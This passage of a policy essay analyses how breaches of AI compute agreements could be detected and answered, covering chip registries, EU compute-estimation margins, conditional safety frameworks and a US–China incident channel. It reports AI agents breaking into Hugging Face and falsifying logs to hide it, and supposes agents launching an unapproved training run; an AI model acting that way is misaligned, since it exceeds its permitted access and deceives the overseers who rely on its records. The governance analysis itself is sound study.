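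The inspectors could avoid this false alarm by assuming 35 percent. But then a developer that reaches 50 percent can finish its declared work in 70 percent of the expected time and use the remaining 7.2 million chip-hours for something else. On H100 chips, that is enough for a secret training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Like state B when it set its alarm line, the inspectors must weigh false alarms against missed violations.

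Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors could help an inefficient developer improve, perhaps with compensation, since a well-run cluster is easier to check. They could also compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. This comparison is also noisy. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips' output varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

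The researchers therefore recommend off-chip devices mainly for agreements that can tolerate some undeclared compute. Such agreements would probably have to come early, because each year developers have more compute and need less of it to reach a given capability. If the unexplained share stays at 30 percent while the cluster grows tenfold, the compute a developer can hide also grows tenfold.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared work took place. They could repeat random segments of a training run on chips they trust and compare the results. Even honest results may not match exactly, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip stores only whole numbers from −128 to 127 and records any larger total as 127. If it adds 127 and 50 first, it records 127, and subtracting 50 leaves 77. If it adds 50 and −50 first, the final total is 127.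 Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, and a cheat can try to produce a false result that is close enough to pass.

### Chips that nobody declared

This applies only to data centres that inspectors know about. Satellite images can help find others, but a state could hide one underground, underwater or inside a building that looks like something else. It could also spread a training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The extra checks would produce more false alarms.

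States could instead keep track of the chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check a random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 randomly chosen chips, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was moved.

But honest owners lose track of equipment too. Suppose they cannot produce one chip in 200, because someone scrapped it or recorded the wrong building. An honest country will then fail to produce at least one of the 300 sampled chips 78 percent of the time. If inspectors treat four or more missing chips as an alarm, α falls to about 7 percent, but β is only about 66 percent. A sample of 3,000 would clearly distinguish the two countries, since the honest one would be missing about 15 chips and the cheating one about 45. These loss rates are invented, and the design of a registry would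 depend heavily on the real one. Chips sold before the registry existed would also be a problem, because inspectors would have to work out who owns them.

### The European margin for estimating compute

The European Union's AI Act already contains a numerical allowance for errors in counting compute. Under the Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

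The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers choose how to estimate their training compute. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission gives a simple formula for providers that know their hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

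Suppose a company plans to train a model on 3,000 H100 chips for 90 days. In the Commission's example, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the company expects 40 percent utilisation, it will estimate 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The table shows what happens if utilisation is higher or lower than expected.

| Utilisation achieved | Actual compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Above the threshold? | Within 30 percent of the estimate? |
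|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.1 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 9.2 | No | Yes |
| 45% | 10.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 11.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 55% | 12.7 | Yes | No |

In the middle of the table, the company has made an acceptable estimate and still crossed the threshold. If the estimate is between about 7.7 and 14.3 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. If the 30 percent represents two standard deviations of a bell curve, a company would have to plan for about 8.0 × 10²⁴ to be 95 percent sure of staying below the threshold. Similarly, a nuclear tester had to design for a yield below 150 kilotons to be sure of staying within that limit.

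The margin covers errors in the estimate and does not raise the threshold. A company that expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP must monitor its actual compute use and notify the Commission if it no longer expects to. In the example, the engineers would notice the higher utilisation within weeks, so an honest company could correct its estimate before the run ended.

The margin could still help a company deliberately avoid the rules. If it expected a utilisation of 50 percent but claimed to expect 40, its estimate would be within 30 percent of the truth. That would break the requirement to use its best judgement, but the Commission would have to find out what the company had believed. The test ban's allowance for "unintended" breaches had the same weakness. The Commission also wouldn't normally see the estimate, because only providers that expect to reach the threshold have to notify the Commission.

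A company can also exceed the threshold by miscounting its training compute. If it generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It need not count failed experiments whose results it discards, or the compute used to train an older model whose outputs help teach the new one. If the company in the example also spent 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating private artificial data and failed to count it, its true total would be 10.2 × 10²⁴, above the threshold even at the planned utilisation.

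A mistake here has limited consequences, because crossing the threshold triggers extra duties, not a ban. A provider can also argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law targets. A treaty that banned larger runs would give developers far more reason to use up the margin, and rival governments more reason to suspect them of it.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

Most of the accidents described so far were human mistakes, such as an engineer misjudging the yield of a test or a worker removing a filter. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can break a rule even when everyone in the organisation meant to keep it.

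In 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they did by falsifying logs. It adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Such incidents weaken some of the signs that help distinguish an accident from a deliberate violation. Concealment usually suggests that a person had something to hide, but here the agents falsified the logs. Repetition is weak evidence of intent when hundreds of copies of the same model act together, since one fault can produce hundreds of violations. The speed of correction is still a useful sign, but it can fairly be measured only from when the company learns of the violation.

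To decide who is to blame for a violation, Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own computers or territory, since they would usually detect them before an international inspector would. A failure to report could then indicate complicity. But if AI agents break a rule without anyone's knowledge, an honest provider or government would have nothing to report until somebody noticed, and could look complicit.

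An AI agent could also cause a breach of an AI treaty. Suppose a company lets agents manage its research, and they start a training run above the agreed limit without anyone's approval. A treaty partner's sensors would record the same chip-hours and power use as if the company's managers had secretly ordered the run. The company could truthfully blame its agents, but a company whose managers had ordered the run could give the same explanation.

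The best evidence would be a record of what people instructed the system to do. The falsified logs at Hugging Face show that inspectors could rely on such a record only if the agents could not alter it.

Another difficulty is that most frontier developers are private companies. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is generally not responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct or adopted it as its own. An AI agreement would therefore need to oblige each government to keep its companies within the limits. A government would then be in breach if it failed to supervise them, whether or not anyone intended the agents' actions.

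The government also has to learn about the incident before it can explain it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could honestly deny a breach that one of its companies had already discovered.

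## Responding to suspected breaches of AI agreements

By December 2026 no treaty limited how capable an AI system a company or state could build, so no government had yet had to respond to a breach of one. The only arrangements were developers' voluntary promises, an accord that six companies had signed at the White House, and a planned warning channel between Washington and Beijing. Few of these covered what happens when another party breaks a promise.

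### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy for controlling severe risks from its models. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

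Parts of the clause resemble arms control. Rigorous confirmation works like a trigger threshold, and staying more protective than the rival is a form of partial matching. But the four conditions do not include asking the rival for an explanation or restoring the old requirement if the rival turns out to be innocent. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

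Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise unconditionally to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with conditional ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

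The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July makes two promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Both cover "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

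OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival does, while Anthropic's promises commit it to raising its safeguards to match its rivals'. Anthropic's promises have a different weakness, because missing evidence has the same effect as a breach. Suppose five competitors all have strong safeguards, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of convincing Anthropic of this. All five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. In the other 41 percent of cases, Anthropic's promise to match them would not apply, even though nobody had done anything wrong. With ten competitors, it would not apply 65 percent of the time.

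Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so a lapse in its promise would not necessarily lead to a race.

### How a false report could lower two sets of safeguards

Suppose developers X and Y each sell a model that refuses 98 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and each has a clause like OpenAI's. When a rival's safeguards appear weaker, a developer may lower its own refusal rate halfway to the rival's, which still leaves it more protective than the rival. A security researcher then reports that X's model refuses only 80 percent, but the researcher tested a version that X supplies only to approved security firms.

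| Step | What happens | X refuses | Y refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both keep their safeguards | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | Y believes the report and moves halfway to 80 | 98% | 89% |
| 2 | X sees Y's real change and moves halfway to 89 | 93.5% | 89% |
| 3 | X sees that Y is still lower and moves again | 91.3% | 89% |
| Later | X continues in the same way | about 89% | 89% |

Both models now let through 11 percent of the dangerous requests instead of 2 percent, and both companies can say they followed their policies. In the launcher game the two states took turns retaliating, but here the safeguards stay at the lower level because the clause gives neither company a reason to raise them again. Another false report could lower them further.

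The condition about overall risk might not stop this. Y can argue that its change makes little difference because attackers could get the same help from X. That would be a good argument if the report were true, but it is false, so Y's change gives attackers help they could not get from X.

Y could have avoided the mistake by testing X's public model itself, or by asking X which version the researcher had used. Safeguards on a product that anyone can buy are much easier to check than a hidden training run.

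Relaxing safeguards is also a poor punishment. When state B builds extra launchers in reply to a breach, state A loses some security. When Y weakens its safeguards, the victims of cyberattacks suffer, and X may lose only some customers. The clause protects Y from a competitive disadvantage but gives X little reason to return to compliance.

The sequence is hypothetical, and in 2026 the two companies mostly responded to each other by tightening their safeguards. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and more outside involvement in testing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Anthropic then announced that staff from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company to test its most advanced models. OpenAI followed by letting outside evaluators, who had previously come in mostly before a release, test models during training. According to 聯合新聞網's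 *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客*, a Taiwanese report that cites Bloomberg, some of them may work in OpenAI's offices. Both companies released cheaper models on the same day, so the pledges had not ended the competition that might make a company want to relax its safeguards.

### An accord and a warning channel

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

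The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the companies commit to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. The accord is therefore not reciprocal. Under its terms, one signatory's lapse does not release the others, and a false alarm cannot set off a cycle of retaliation.

The accord also does not help a company that suspects another of a breach. Each signatory's auditor reports to that signatory's own board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and a company could perhaps raise its suspicion at those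 meetings.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House had announced a US–China channel for communicating about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the wider dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

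The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Until they do, the two countries can use the channel to warn each other about accidents, but neither has a limit that the other could accuse it of breaking.

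Analysts who spoke to VOA expected different incidents to prompt a response. Paul Triolo expected warnings when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

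A warning helps the other side make Sisson's distinction, but only if governments know about their own companies' accidents. Suppose one in ten harmful intrusions by one country's AI agents into the other's networks is deliberate, and its government warns of 70 percent of the accidents and, as a cover story, 5 percent of the attacks. An intrusion without a warning then has a 26 percent chance of being deliberate, compared with less than 1 percent for an intrusion with one. If companies tell their government so little that it can warn of only 20 percent of accidents, an intrusion without a warning has a 12 percent chance of being deliberate, barely above the original 10 percent. This is a good reason for the domestic reporting rules that Triolo thinks both countries need first.

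### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes rules that go further than these commitments. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause the related work and notify the others. The others would then pause too, and all would resume only when adequate precautions were in place.

If all developers pause whenever one developer's model fails a test, nobody has to decide who is to blame, as in Green and Porter's price wars. A developer that reports a failed test doesn't fall behind, so it has less reason to hide the result. But a false alarm also stops the whole industry. If five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 33 percent. A developer far behind the leaders might even welcome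 a pause.

Alaga and Schuett regarded antitrust law as a major obstacle to their proposal. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and the theory of trigger thresholds came from studying cartels that did so. The proposal has four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. A legal requirement would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the state rather than an agreement among themselves.

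Antitrust law may also discourage companies from seeking clarification privately. If Y's managers ask X what it is about to release and with which safeguards, they are discussing future products with a competitor, which their lawyers would probably advise against. A government office or a shared auditor could ask for them.

### The threat of sabotage

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some research. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

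Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a similar threat could work without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert interference and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025) object in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that a state might not see how close a rival was to a dangerous system, and that sabotage might not delay the rival for long. A bid for dominance has no clear definition, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake. In the earlier example where 49 percent of alarms were real, a state that responded to every alarm with sabotage would target an innocent rival about half the time.

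Covert sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an accident. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips and bad code, so the target may never learn that it was punished. Once it knows that rivals use sabotage, it may blame them for ordinary failures. If an AI agent broke into a foreign company's computers by mistake, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the break-in could look like the start of a campaign against AI projects in the company's country. A state that relied on the threat of sabotage would therefore need the incident channel more than one that didn't.

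### What carries over from arms control

Allowances for accidental violations suit procedural rules. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a set of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company disclosed these technical breaches itself. Its website still lists them and says they posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). After the lapses, the company extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests. That may have been sensible, but a rival could not have told from outside whether the company was correcting a bad rule or loosening an inconvenient one.

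The European Union's AI Office made a more formal allowance for developers that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The office said that during the first year it would treat signatories that did not carry out every commitment at once as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. The Commission's power to fine providers was to begin in August 2026. Unlike the test ban's exception for "slight" breaches, this allowance had an end date, which made clear that the rule had not permanently changed. It would not help with mistakes that continue after the first year.

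Neutral assessors would be valuable, since Park found that an opinion published by an impartial body makes retaliation easier to coordinate. The evaluators of 2026 do not yet form such a body. Anthropic chose Accenture, while OpenAI was talking to other organisations, including the AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research. If one evaluator worked inside both companies and could publish its findings, each company could rely on that evaluator's account of the other. Anthropic already asks the outside reviewers of its periodic risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days, but they assess the company's report and do not investigate a rival's complaint.

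A reprisal must withhold something that the accused values and that the other side can restore. Remote access to AI chips fits well, because a government can cut it off and restore it quickly but can't recall chips it has already let a rival buy. But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump said a few days later that he would accept selling China no chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the two countries' détente. If Washington withholds chips however China behaves, it can't also threaten to withhold them after a breach. The United States had the same problem under New START when it barred Russian inspectors who had already stopped coming.

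Retaliation is harder to aim at the violator when an agreement has many parties. The law of treaties lets a state specially affected by a breach suspend the treaty towards the violator alone, but a developer cannot weaken its safeguards towards only one rival. If developer Y relaxes its safeguards in response to a suspected breach by developer X, a third developer that has kept its promises then has two competitors with weaker safeguards. Withholding something from X instead would not affect the third developer.

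### Months instead of years

The United States took from 1973 to 1977 to become convinced that new Soviet silos contained launch-control posts. Waiting carried little risk, because it could keep watching the silos, and they would have been dangerous only if the Soviets had put missiles in them.

Anthropic's policy includes an example of ordinary AI progress in which developers' compute and the efficiency of their algorithms both triple each year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. If one party to a treaty freezes its work and another secretly continues, the violator's lead grows every month the parties spend arguing.

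| Time to settle the dispute | Lead if both compute and algorithms keep growing | Lead if only algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 9 times | 3 times |
| 4 years | 6,561 times | 81 times |

The middle column is probably too pessimistic, since after four years the violator would have to hide 81 times as much compute as it started with. The right-hand column is more worrying because better algorithms need no new buildings. Even in that column, an inquiry as slow as the one about the silos would come far too late.

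The promises also change within months. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A partner that complained about a breach in March might be arguing by May about a text that no longer applied. An agreement would have to fix the wording for longer, or state which version governs a complaint.

One remedy is to stop the suspected activity first and resolve the dispute afterwards. OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which suggests that a short pause is practical. If a treaty let a party demand such a pause on moderately strong evidence, an innocent developer would lose about 4 percent of a year's progress. The parties could reserve sanctions, or leaving the treaty, for much stronger evidence. A rival might demand pauses only to slow a competitor, so the treaty would need to limit how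 often each party could do so, or require the accuser to pause as well.

### The case for strictness

A government that exceeds a limit on heavy water can correct the breach by exporting the surplus. If a developer trains a forbidden model and then deletes it, its researchers still keep what they learned, and inspectors could hardly prove that no copy remained. Correction is the best sign that a breach was a mistake, but it is therefore weaker evidence under an AI agreement, and tolerating the breach can leave the violator with a permanent advantage.

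The trigger model supports strictness when the temptation to cheat is large. In the earlier examples, a period of mutual compliance was worth 1 point and cheating brought half a point. If B sets the highest threshold, it almost never raises a false alarm, but it cannot deter a cheat who would gain more than about 1.8 points, even if a single alarm ends the agreement for good. If B accepts a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent, it can deter gains of up to about 5.3 points. No other threshold does much better with the same sensors. A lasting lead in AI could well be worth more than that, and a state with such a lead might no longer care whether the agreement survived. Negotiators would then need better sensors, or a limit low enough that one violation does not bring a decisive lead.

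An unconditional commitment to pause has a different advantage, because it cannot lapse over a false report about a rival or a rival's failure to prove its innocence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy a massive change, and argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on others, it could have written that from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned commitments as a question of trust. Rivals cannot plan around promises that a company withdraws under competitive pressure, so such promises are a weak basis for reciprocity.

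Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, adds in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he concedes that they were easy to read as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

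Laws can impose some of the strict limits that companies will not promise to keep. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company meets legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can reconsider those practices when a rival drops a safeguard, but a rival's conduct would presumably not excuse it from a legal duty. In the example of X and Y, a law requiring both models to refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous requests would have stopped the decline at that level, even if Y had believed the false report.
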